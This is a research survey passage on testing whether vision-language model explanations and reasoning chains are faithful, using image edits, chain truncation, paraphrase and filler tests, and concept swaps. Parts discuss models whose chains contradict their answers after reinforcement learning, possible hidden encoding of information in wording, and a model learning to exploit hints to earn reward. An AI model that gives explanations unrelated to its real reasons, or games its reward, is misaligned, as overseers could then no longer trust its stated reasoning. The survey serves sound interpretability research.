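A positive value means that moving the features slightly toward the phrase raises the class score. FaithTrace ranks 130 phrases this way and outputs the best few. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the phrases from the class name alone, and a VLM writes the other 30 using the image.

An invented example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a classifier has only two features, red feathers and snow, and computes its cardinal score as 1 × red + 3 × snow. A photograph with 2 units of red and 1 of snow scores 5; 2 points come from red feathers and 3 from snow. For simplicity, let each phrase point exactly along its own feature, and let $h$ leave the features unchanged.

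- **Sammani and Deligiannis:** the cosine similarity with the image is 0.89 for "red feathers" and 0.45 for "snow", so the text would favor the feathers.
- **FaithTrace:** the influence is −2.24 for "red feathers" and +2.24 for "snow", so the snow comes first.

FaithTrace correctly identifies the snow, but its negative value for red feathers is misleading because red feathers raise the score. The value is negative because becoming more similar to "red feathers" means having relatively less snow. FaithTrace can also select features that are absent. In a photograph with 2 units of red and no snow, "snow" would have an influence of 3 because adding snow would raise the score, even though snow contributed nothing to the label.

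The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the top phrase from each method. Text-To-Concept picks the phrase most similar to the whole image. TEXTER, which the same researchers introduced in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), first tries to isolate the features that mattered for the decision.

| Method | Mean influence | Phrases with negative influence |
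|---|---|---|
| Random phrase from the same list | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

FaithTrace was bound to win this comparison because it picks the phrase with the highest influence from the list all the methods share. Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the features by larger amounts and measured the classifier's confidence, and FaithTrace won again. That is slightly stronger evidence, but they moved the features in the same directions FaithTrace uses to choose phrases.

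The random phrases are a useful baseline that WeNLEX lacks. Most had a negative influence, even though language models had proposed them as typical of the class. This could mean that plausible features often don't drive the prediction, but it could also be partly an effect of the method, as with the red feathers in the example.

FaithTrace's most interesting results concern the classifier's mistakes. When a classifier labeled a jay as a little blue heron, FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat" as the main reason. The explanation is plausible because most training images of that heron show wetlands, but Yamauchi and colleagues didn't test it by replacing the photo's background and checking whether the label changed.

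### Separate networks and single sentences

When a separate network writes the explanation for a frozen classifier, asking for an explanation can't change the label or reduce accuracy. But a bad explanation may come from the explanation network instead of the classifier. For example, Sammani and Deligiannis used GPT-2 to write explanations and found that glass jars in the background led it to mention garlic powder. A developer reading this explanation can't tell whether the classifier responded to anything like garlic or GPT-2 added it.

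To apply these methods to a VLM without changing its labels, developers could freeze one copy as the classifier and train a second copy to write the explanations. The explanations would then describe the labels the first copy gives without step-by-step reasoning, which may differ from those it gives with it. None of the four methods was tested this way. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues included a VLM, Qwen-VL, but replaced its text output with a classification head.

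The methods also produce less text than a chain of thought:

| Method | Example explanations needed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| WeNLEX | Five per diagnosis | One sentence per predicted diagnosis |
| Sammani and Deligiannis | None | One sentence with the label and a reason |
| FaithTrace | None | A ranked list of short phrases |
| CAuSE | One for each training example that the classifier gets right | One sentence with the label and a reason |

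None of these methods produces steps that build on one another. FaithTrace comes closest, since each phrase has its own score and researchers can test it separately. A program could remove any phrases that don't fit the image, then use fixed templates, as WISE does, to turn the rest into sentences. But the order of the sentences would reflect only how strongly each feature affects the class score, not a sequence of steps in the classifier's computation.

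## Testing explanations by editing the image

If a model labels a bird "northern cardinal" and gives its crest as a reason, removing the crest from the photograph should affect the model's output. Tests based on this idea have four steps:

1. List the visual concepts that the explanation cites.
2. Change one of them in the image and keep the rest as it was.
3. Ask the model the same question about the new image.
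4. Compare the new label, and in some tests the new explanation, with the old ones.

These tests need no access to the model's parameters, so they also work on commercial models. They show whether an explanation names features that the label depends on, but not whether the label depends on the chain.

### Covering the cited region

The simplest edit is deletion, which means covering the cited region, as in the WeNLEX test on X-rays. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) used deletion on ImageNet in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*. They explained a conventional classifier, ResNet-18, with a separate pipeline. It finds the ten neurons that contributed most to the label, describes the pattern each one detects and where that pattern appeared, and has GPT-4 turn this list into a paragraph.

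Annotators read each explanation and covered the parts of the image it cited with white rectangles, up to half of the image's area. In the opposite test, they left only the cited parts visible. The table shows how often the label changed and how far the probability of the original label fell. For a faithful explanation, both measures should be high in the first test and low in the second.

| Source of the explanation | Cited parts covered: label changed | Drop in probability | Only cited parts visible: label changed | Drop in probability |
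|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning system | 50% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.38 |
| NLX-GPT, a trained explanation writer | 60% | 0.30 | 84% | 0.40 |
| Neuron pipeline | 88% | 0.46 | 66% | 0.26 |

Covering what the captions mention changed half of the labels, even though the captioning system has no information about the classifier. Captions usually mention the main object, and hiding that object affects almost any classifier. The pipeline's 88% should therefore be judged by how far it exceeds 50%. Some of that difference may arise because the pipeline's explanations are longer and name more regions, such as "the lower half", so annotators may have covered more of the image.

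Deletion also can't reveal what an explanation leaves out. Wojciechowski and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to drop detected patterns that don't fit the class, such as animal heads for the class "dentist". If a classifier relied on such a pattern, the explanation would omit it, and covering the cited regions would not expose the omission.

### Replacing the cited feature

Covering a bird's crest with a white rectangle hides it but also adds something that no bird photograph contains. An image editor can instead replace the crest with a smooth head. Ding and colleagues automated this approach in Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT). A VLM answers a question about an image and then, in the same conversation, explains its answer by citing the most important visual feature. A language model picks out that feature and writes an instruction for an image editor. The VLM then answers and explains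 again for the edited image.

A judge model gives each edit two scores:

- **Prediction Change Score (PCS):** 1 if the new answer fits the edit, otherwise 0.
- **Natural Language Explanation Concept Consistency (NCC):** 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit, otherwise 0.

The Counterfactual Consistency Score (CCS) is the product of the two, averaged over the $k$ concepts that the test edits:

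$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{PCS}_i \cdot \text{NCC}_i$$

In one example, a VLM identified a sport as rugby from the oval ball. The editor replaced the ball with a round soccer ball, but the VLM still answered "rugby" and still described the ball as oval, so both scores were 0. In another, the editor gave a domestic shorthair cat the coat of a Siamese. The VLM changed its answer to Siamese and cited the dark ears and face, so both scores were 1.

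Suppose a model cites red feathers, a crest and a thick orange bill as its reasons for "northern cardinal". An editor changes each feature in a separate copy of the photograph, and the judge expects a different species each time. The results are invented:

| Edit | New answer | New explanation | PCS | NCC | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red feathers become blue | Blue jay | Cites blue feathers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
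| Crest becomes a smooth head | Summer tanager | Still cites a crest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thick bill becomes needle-shaped | Northern cardinal | Cites a needle-shaped bill | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The CCS is 1/3 because the answer and the explanation are both right for one edit in three. Multiplying the average PCS by the average NCC would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is wrong because the averages don't show whether the answer and the explanation are right for the same edits.

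Ding and colleagues tested five VLMs on 120 questions from OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures whose answers require general knowledge. They made one edit per question.

| Model | PCS | NCC | CCS, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 ± 0.116 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 ± 0.092 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 ± 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 ± 0.036 |
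| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 ± 0.042 |

Gemini's answer and explanation both failed on about 22% of the edits, and only one of the two failed on about 11%. On about 16% of the edits, Llama gave a suitable new answer but its explanation didn't reflect the change.

The scores depend heavily on the language model used as the judge. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop as large as its lead over the next-best model. The judge model also chose the concepts and wrote the editing instructions, so the drop may not come from the judging alone. Changing the image editor changed the score by at most 0.03. Ding and colleagues recommend using the more powerful language model, but a higher score doesn't show that a judge is more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also from the same model family as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it scored.

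The VLMs explained their answers only after giving them, so the results may not apply to reasoning chains written before a label. Checking the new answers would be easier in classification, though. General questions need a judge to decide which answer fits an edited image, but a classification test has a fixed list of classes, so an expert could write down in advance which species fits each edited bird and a program could check the label.

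### Redundant evidence

An explanation can be faithful even if the model's label stays the same after an edit. If an editor recolors the cardinal's feathers brown, the crest and bill still identify the species, and the bird would resemble a female cardinal. A model that used all three features could correctly keep its label, but under the judge's instructions in the 2025 version of EDCT, an unchanged answer counts as a sign of failure.

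Bird classifiers do have this kind of redundancy. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer that scores each part of a bird separately, and tests it on 60 photographs from CUB that it classified correctly. Removing a single part changed the prediction in only 2% of cases. Replacing the part with the same part from the species the model ranked second changed the prediction to that species in 14% of cases, and in 60% when the part was the breast and belly. Swapping parts one after another, starting with the one that contributed most, eventually changed the prediction to the second-ranked species for 97% of the photographs.

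The effect of a swap is easy to predict in this classifier because each part's score depends on that part alone. In a version where information flows freely between parts, as in most VLMs, swaps changed the prediction to the other species a third as often. The swapped part still favored the original species in 86% of the edits because the network processed it together with the rest of the original bird. Editing one feature may therefore have even less effect on a VLM.

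*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger version of EDCT that allows for redundancy. An unchanged answer now counts as consistent if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation stops citing the altered feature. The benchmark has 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. The six models tested scored between 0.44 and 0.60, and Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest.

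The new rule fails fewer faithful explanations, but it also passes some unfaithful ones. For example, the model that cites red feathers and a crest actually recognizes cardinals by red feathers and snow. After an editor removes the crest, the model still answers "northern cardinal" but now cites red feathers and a thick bill. The original explanation passes because those features support the label, even though the crest never affected the model's answer. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

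Joint edits, which change several cited features at once, can show whether a model relies on any of them. Suppose two models both cite red feathers and a crest. One needs at least one of these features to give its answer, while the other relies only on the snow in the image. Removing a single feature would leave both models' answers unchanged, but removing both features would change the first model's answer.

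| Edit | Model that needs red feathers or a crest | Model that relies on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers become brown | Northern cardinal | Northern cardinal |
| Crest disappears | Northern cardinal | Northern cardinal |
| Both | Another label | Northern cardinal |
| Snow becomes summer leaves | Northern cardinal | Another label |

Editing both of the bird's features together distinguishes the models, but editing either one alone does not. Testing every combination soon takes many edits, since five features have 31 combinations. A shorter procedure is to edit each feature alone, then all of them together, and to test other combinations only if the joint edit changes the label.

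### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

An incomplete explanation can also pass an edit test. Suppose a model gives "red feathers" as its only reason for the label "northern cardinal". If turning the feathers blue changes the label, the test confirms that the label depended on their color. But scarlet tanagers are also red, so something the explanation leaves out, perhaps the crest or the snow, must have led the model to choose the cardinal.

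Researchers can test whether the cited features are sufficient by keeping them and changing everything else. Wojciechowski and colleagues did this in their second test, and 66% of the labels changed even though everything the pipeline had cited was still visible. The explanations may have left out important evidence, but the white rectangles around the visible parts may also have confused the classifier.

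A more natural test would add the cited features to an image of a similar species. If a model's explanation for the label "northern cardinal" cites red feathers and a crest, an editor could give a scarlet tanager a crest and red wings and see whether its label changes to "northern cardinal". If the label stays "scarlet tanager", the explanation is probably incomplete. *Keeping Parts Honest* reports a similar edit that gave a Brewer's blackbird the wing of a red-winged blackbird. The paper's classifier then labeled the bird a red-winged blackbird.

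### Edits that fail or spill over

An edit test is reliable only if the edited images show the requested changes. Image editors sometimes fail to follow an instruction, especially when it conflicts with what a species normally looks like. When Bader and colleagues asked an image generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay. In EDCT, the judge receives the editing instruction and the model's replies but not the edited image. If an edit failed to remove a bird's crest, a model that correctly mentioned the crest would lose points.

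To avoid such failures in their bird pictures, Bader and colleagues generated 500 images for each combination of species and new attribute, then kept the 50 in which a VLM was most confident that the attribute was visible. After people had also checked samples, 768 of the original 1,485 combinations remained. People then judged the new attribute correct 98.9% of the time. However, the filter might favor changes that VLMs detect easily, which would make the pictures less suitable for finding changes that VLMs miss.

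The opposite problem is spill-over, where an edit changes more than it should. An editor that removes the crest may also change the shape of the head or melt some of the snow. If the label then changes, the crest may have had nothing to do with it. The 2026 version of EDCT checks for this by outlining the target region and measuring the share of pixels that changed inside it, $r_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $r_{\text{out}}$. It accepts an edit if

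$$r_{\text{in}} > 10\% \quad \text{and} \quad r_{\text{out}} < 30\%$$

Failed edits get one more attempt, and the test excludes those that fail again. Two people also checked 128 edits by hand, and the program agreed with them in 90% and 95% of cases. But the 30% limit is too loose for classes that differ in small details. In the cardinal photograph, more than a quarter of the snow could change without the program rejecting the edit.

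A precise edit can still produce a bird that doesn't exist. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) describes edits to one or several attributes at a time for a bird classifier, and notes that the edited birds don't match realistic species. Researchers can use such a bird to measure whether the classifier responds to a feature, but they can't always decide which new label would be right. Borrowing a feature from a real rival species makes the expected label clearer. synCUB, a collection of edited bird photographs, does this with reference pictures. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the editor receives the original photograph and a second one that shows the desired attribute, and must preserve the pose and background.

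Realistic edits are not always more informative than crude ones. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the regions of X-rays that influenced VLMs' answers. The regions found by blacking out rectangles overlapped more with the correct regions than those found by repainting the rectangles with an image editor (37.9% compared with 32.3%).

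### Control edits

Even a clean edit needs to be compared with a control edit, which uses the same editor on an area of about the same size but changes a feature the explanation doesn't cite. If changing the bird's crest alters 40% of labels but changing the twig under the bird alters 38%, the model is sensitive to editing in general, and the result is hardly evidence that it used the crest. Another useful control is to run the photograph through the editor without asking for any visible change.

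Xiong and colleagues used two kinds of control and found that blacking out the region their method had selected lowered the probability of the original answer far more than blacking out a same-sized region elsewhere. The WeNLEX deletion test lacked this comparison.

One benchmark built with control edits asked six VLMs whether an X-ray showed a certain finding, such as an enlarged heart. For each correct answer, an image editor removed the finding from the area that experts had marked, which should change the answer. As a control, it then edited the rest of the X-ray, which should not change the answer. For every model, most correct answers failed this combined test. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly, but only 3.0% of its answers were correct and passed the test. For MedGemma-4B, which was trained on medical data, the figures were 57.9% and 19.9%.

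These low rates don't prove that the models ignored the evidence. All the X-rays showed the finding in question, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been right every time but would never have changed its answer. The marked area may also have missed some of the evidence, such as the size of the heart relative to the chest. The experts, not the models, chose what to edit, so the test measures whether answers depend on the expected region rather than whether explanations are faithful.

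Edits to uncited features can also uncover what an explanation leaves out. If replacing the snow with leaves changes the label "northern cardinal" more often than removing the crest does, an explanation that cites only the bird has omitted an important factor. Researchers have to guess which omitted features to test, but backgrounds, lighting and nearby objects are sensible places to start. (Adding a misleading cue to the image is a related test.)

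### Probability shifts instead of label changes

A label changes only when another class overtakes it, so counting changed labels misses many effects. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a shift in a class's probability from 49% to 51% can change the label, while a much larger shift from 1% to 49% may not. They therefore measure an edit's impact by the total variation distance between the probabilities before it, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

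$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \lvert P(y) - Q(y) \rvert$$

Suppose replacing the snow with leaves lowers the probability of "northern cardinal" from 95% to 55% and raises "scarlet tanager" from 3% to 43%, while "blue jay" stays at 2%. The label is still "northern cardinal", but the distance is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0) / 2 = 0.40, so the snow clearly mattered.

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) gradually changed the fur color in pictures of cats and dogs. A classifier trained on dark dogs changed its label abruptly. A classifier trained on unbiased data did not change its label on average, but its score for "cat" rose as the edit became stronger.

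Siegel and colleagues also looked at how often explanations mention factors that don't matter. They built on an earlier counterfactual test for text-only models, which inserts a word into the input. If the word changes the answer, the new explanation should mention it. But an explanation that simply repeats the whole input would always pass. Their correlational counterfactual test instead measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. It computes the correlation between the impact $I_i$ of each edit and whether the explanation mentions the edited feature ($M_i$ = 1 or 0):

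$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})(M_i - \bar{M})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})^2}}$$

The test normally covers many inputs, but four invented edits to the cardinal photograph show how it works. Suppose the impact is 0.60 for the red feathers, 0.40 for the snow, and 0.05 each for the crest and the bill. The correlation is 0.21 for an explanation that mentions the red feathers and the crest, and 0.95 for one that mentions the red feathers and the snow.

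The two tests can lead to different conclusions. On common-sense questions, explanations from the largest Llama 2 model failed to mention an influential word only 24.1% of the time, the best result on any of the three datasets. But the correlation was only 0.083, because the explanations repeated much of the question whether or not the repeated words mattered. On e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.411. An explanation that lists every visible feature of a bird in an image would have the same weakness as the explanations that repeated the question.

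*Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* (Süss, 2026), a TU Wien thesis, adapted both tests to images. The visual counterfactual test (vCT) and the visual correlational counterfactual test (vCCT) use software that removes whole objects from a picture. Süss applied them to seven VLMs on SNLI-VE, the same picture-and-sentence task as e-SNLI-VE. The explanations were mostly faithful, but some were consistently unfaithful. Explanations written after the answer were more faithful than those written before it.

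That advantage may not hold for other tasks. Siegel and colleagues also found higher correlations for answer-first explanations on e-SNLI, the text counterpart of SNLI-VE, but the explanation-first order did better on a task about spotting the sentence that violates common sense. Both results held for all three model sizes. Removing whole objects is of limited use for fine-grained classification. Removing the snow or a feeder from a photograph tests the background's influence, but removing the bird leaves nothing to classify. Testing the influence of the bird's features would require edits to single attributes, like those in synCUB.

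As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test that edits the features cited in a VLM's explanations of fine-grained classes, although the tools for one exist. Researchers could use the vCCT with attribute edits and include both cited and uncited features. When the answer comes before the explanation, they could read the class probabilities directly from an open model. When the explanation comes first, the probability of a label depends on it, so they would have to sample several explanations for each image and compare how often each label appears.

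Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities. For these, a simpler version of the correlation could help, which records only whether the label changed but still compares mentioned and unmentioned features. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that this version reproduced most of the variation in the original test's scores on text. When few classes change under any single edit, as in the bird experiments, the test would need joint edits to produce enough label changes to compare.

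## Testing explanations by editing their text or tracing their inputs

Researchers test whether a model's label depends on its step-by-step explanation by editing the explanation while keeping the image the same. Another method changes neither and measures how much each part of the input contributed to the label and to the explanation.

### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrases and filler

The standard text edits come from the 2023 experiments of Lanham and colleagues on a text-only model. For the chain "The bird has red feathers. It has a crest. It has no black wings.", they would work like this:

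- **Truncation:** the experimenter keeps only the first sentence or two, or none, and the model answers at once.
- **Mistake:** a helper model makes one sentence false, such as "It has no crest". The tested model continues the chain from there and then answers.
- **Paraphrase:** a helper model rewords the beginning of the chain without access to the question, and the tested model continues from there.
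- **Filler:** a row of dots replaces the whole chain.

If truncating the chain or adding a mistake to it changes the label, the model was probably using the chain. The other two edits test whether the chain helps in ways a reader can't see. If paraphrasing lowers accuracy, the model may have encoded information in its choice of words. If dots raise accuracy as much as sentences do, the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the stated reasons. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrased chains led to about the same accuracy as the originals, and that dots didn't improve accuracy over answering directly.

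For truncation, they plotted how often the model already gave its final answer against how much of the chain it was given. They then measured the area above the curve, which would be 0 if the chain never changed the answer. Algebra questions had the largest area, 0.44, consistent with the earlier results. A set of logic questions had the second largest, 0.26, even though chains raised accuracy on them by only 1 point.

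VLMs seem to settle on an answer early. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that their final answer often already had the highest probability before the chain of thought began or within its first few steps. Cutting the chain at different points had little effect on models not specifically trained to reason.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, replaced the chains of thought of five VLMs with a short, uninformative sentence. All five were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. On questions about counting and spatial relations, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by more than 5 points in the other two. The chains still had some effect, because the models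 became less certain of their answers when the chains were replaced.

When Zhang put neutral filler directly before the answer, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points because the filler changed which option letter the models preferred. The filler control described earlier avoided this by using a separate turn of the conversation.

### Harmless edits as a control

As with edits to the image, a changed label is evidence only if harmless edits change fewer labels. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, ran all four edits on three VLMs. One of their tasks, VALSE, requires choosing which of two captions fits a picture. They counted a changed answer as a pass for three of the edits and as a failure for paraphrasing. Converting all four scores into the share of answers that changed makes them comparable:

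| Model | Truncation | Filler | Mistake | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 36% | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 45% | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 51% | 52% | 57% | 52% |

Rewording the chain changed about as many answers as adding a false statement to it. Either the paraphrases often altered the meaning or, more likely, these models' answers were unstable under any edit. Either way, the changed answers don't show that the answers depended on the content of the chains.

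When the models could answer freely, nearly every edit, including every paraphrase, changed the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank explain that a change in wording may or may not be a change in meaning. For example, one model first placed a horse "on sidewalk" and then at a "city intersection". Classification mostly avoids this problem because a program can match each answer to a class before comparing the answers.

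### Swapping one concept

The most direct way to test an explanation made of concepts is to change one concept in the text. Suppose a VLM writes "red feathers, crest" for the cardinal photograph. An experimenter keeps the photograph but changes the text to "blue feathers, crest", which describes a blue jay, and has the model finish with a label.

A concept bottleneck model shows what full dependence on the text would look like. With the invented weights used earlier, changing red to blue gives the jay 4 points, the cardinal 2 and the tanager −2, so the label becomes "blue jay". A VLM still has the photograph, which makes its response harder to interpret:

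| Label after the swap | What it could mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | The label follows the written concepts, even against the image | Reword "red feathers" as "crimson plumage", which should change nothing |
| Northern cardinal | The model ignores the chain, or it rejects the false statement | Repeat the swap on a photograph too blurred to settle the species |
| Scarlet tanager or another class | The edit disturbed the model, which did not use the new concept as evidence | Swap a concept that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of branch |

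The second outcome, an unchanged label, is the most ambiguous. The model may have checked "blue feathers" against the photograph and correctly relied on the photograph, or it may never use its chain. Blurring the photograph can help distinguish these cases, because only a model that uses its chain should then respond to the swap. Letting the model continue the chain can also help, since it may write that the feathers are red.

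The closest published test on VLMs seems to be Zhang's, which used spatial questions. Zhang corrected the first spatial claim in each chain. Five of six models then scored 14.3 to 34.9 points higher than when they answered directly, while the sixth scored 12.3 points lower. Zhang also tracked the answer sentence by sentence and found that chains ending in a wrong answer usually went wrong at a single sentence. In 88% of the cases Zhang checked, this sentence stated a spatial relation that contradicted the image.

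Zhang's image swaps, described earlier, gave similar results on photographs. Mirroring the image shifted direct answers by 69.6 points on average, but shifted answers given after a fixed reasoning chain by only 3.4 points. The image may also lose influence as the chain grows. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested whether models still took in the image with different amounts of their reasoning left in the context. For one large Qwen3-VL model, accuracy fell from 74.0% with no reasoning to 31.0% with all of it.

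A label can depend on the chain without following logically from it. In 24% of the cases where a chain turned a right answer into a wrong one, Zhang's models stated a relation correctly and then chose the wrong option. Most of these errors came from questions that reversed the relation, for example when a model wrote that the circle was in front of the square and then had to decide whether the square was behind the circle.

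Truncation and concept swaps can give results that seem to conflict. A model might answer "northern cardinal" with no chain but "blue jay" after a chain with swapped concepts. The model didn't need the original chain to reach its label, yet the edited chain overrode the image. The chain would look irrelevant if only the truncation result were reported and essential if only the swap result were.

### When the chain gives away the answer

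A model whose chain ends "so this is a northern cardinal" could give that label even if it ignored every concept earlier in the chain. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this effect in text-only models on math problems. For a 3B model, corrupting the last third of each chain lowered accuracy by 76 points when the chain ended with an explicit answer. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points.

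Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters were then almost never right, but a 14B model followed the wrong answer 30% of the time and a 32B model about 1%. The problem may therefore be smaller for the strongest current models.

The *answer-only control* measures how much of a chain's effect comes from the answer it suggests. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used it in their experiments with misleading cues. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about 50 recolored photographs that contained cues pointing to a wrong answer, and put different texts before its answer:

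| Text before the answer | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Chain the model had written with the misleading cues | 3 |
| Chain it had written without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it had given without the cues | 38 |
| Chain written without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The bare answer worked better than the chain, and the chain without its answer barely helped, so the third row does not show that good reasoning protects a model from misleading cues. The model adopted the suggested answer for all 50 photographs, including the 12 where it was wrong.

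The experiment doesn't show that visual reasoning is useless. Without their answers, the chains were mostly general strategies, plus visual claims that nobody had verified. They also differed in length from the bare answers. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test chains from other photographs, a comparison that would show whether any chain-like text has an effect.

A concept swap needs the same precaution. If the chain still ends in "northern cardinal" after "red" becomes "blue", an unchanged label is weak evidence about whether the model used the concepts. The experimenter should remove the species name from the chain, and also test the model with only the species name and with no text. Before any corruption test, Garcia recommends checking that the model does better with the original chain than with the question alone. If it doesn't, its answer may survive an edit only because it never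 depended on the chain.

### Contradictions after reinforcement learning

Sometimes a model's final answer contradicts the conclusion of its chain. If a chain ends with "so it is a scarlet tanager" and the label is "northern cardinal", the chain can't be a faithful explanation of that label. Zhao and colleagues counted these contradictions by using a judge model to compare each chain's conclusion with the final answer. Three different judge models gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of replies, depending on the dataset.

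Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on spatial and counting questions. A reply earned a reward of 0.1 for the right format and 1 if the answer was also correct, whether or not the reasoning agreed with the answer. Accuracy rose during training, but the reasoning chains generally became less consistent with the answers, even on questions without misleading text.

Zhao and colleagues also began the chains of the five ready-made reasoning models with a false statement. Many of the correct answers contradicted the chains that preceded them. The models that kept the most correct answers were also the most inconsistent, including on ordinary questions. Ignoring a false chain helps accuracy, but the reader gets an explanation for a different answer. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google contradicted themselves much less often. The comparison isn't exact,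 because their chains can't be edited directly and Zhao and colleagues had to instruct them to start from the false statement.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and its chain agreed with that answer, which preserved consistency between the two. But when the training questions also included true and false hints, the model learned to rely on the true hints, which easily earned the full reward, instead of learning to tell them from false ones. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed.

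Zhao and colleagues call their measure faithfulness but note that it covers only whether the reasoning chain agrees with the answer. A model that recognizes the cardinal by the snow and then writes a matching description of its crest would get a perfect score. Contradictions can therefore rule out some chains, but a chain that agrees with the answer may still be unfaithful.

### Editing the words or the image crops

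Some VLMs include images in their chains. They use a tool to zoom in on part of the image, then add the crop to the input for the next step. A bird classifier of this kind might crop the head, write that the bird has a crest, and then give the label.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether such models use the crops. They edited the text by having GPT-4o insert mistakes, and edited the crops by replacing them with regions that barely overlapped the originals. Each time, they kept the other part of the chain fixed. They define the effect of editing the text $T$ while keeping the crops $V$, and the reverse, as

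$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(T), V] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid T, V], \qquad \text{VE} = \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(V), T] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid V, T]$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $do$ marks the edited part. A judge model also decided whether the crops supported the model's answer (relevance) and whether they were enough to answer the question correctly (sufficiency). The table shows results on V\* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large pictures. The last row is the model that Liu and colleagues trained to fix the problem.

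| Model | Effect of editing text (points) | Effect of replacing crops (points) | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | 50.00% | 59.41% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | 26.23% | 40.98% |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −17.80 | −3.66 | 61.26% | 75.92% |

Replacing the crops hardly affected the two existing models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the crops. But the test kept the text fixed, including anything the model had written after zooming in. If the original crop led the model to write "it has a crest", that sentence remained after the crop was replaced. The test therefore measures only a crop's direct effect on the answer, not its effect through the text.

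*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested the total effect by corrupting crops while the model was still reasoning, so later steps could change too. On the same benchmark, accuracy fell by 18.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 16.8 for Qwen3-VL-4B and 51.2 for Mini-o3, even when the experimenters made models answer after using up their crops. These are different models, so they may use crops more. But the two results are compatible if crops mostly affect the answer through the text that follows them.

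To make crops more informative, Liu and colleagues added a term to the reward in reinforcement learning:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha \, r_s \, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\text{average number of crop tokens in the group}}{\text{number of crop tokens in this response}}$$

The sufficiency reward $r_s$ is 1 if a second VLM can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality reward $r_m$ favors small crops. If three responses use 100, 200 and 300 tokens for their crops, their values of $r_m$ are 2, 1 and 0.67. Without $r_m$, the model learned to crop very large regions, sometimes the entire image. Such crops are sufficient but don't show where the evidence is.

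The method needs only correct answers as supervision, so it would also work with class labels. It improved the sufficiency score, but the training rewarded nearly the same thing. Compared with Pixel-Reasoner, the effect of replacing crops rose by about 2 points and the effect of editing the text rose by almost 10, so the trained model relied on its text even more than before. For birds, the reward would favor a tight crop of the head, from which another model can recognize a cardinal. A model that had already recognized the bird from the snow could earn the same reward by producing that crop.

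### Comparing input contributions with CC-SHAP

Without editing the explanation, Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP measures how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two profiles. If the answer depended mostly on the snow and the explanation mostly on the bird, the score is low.

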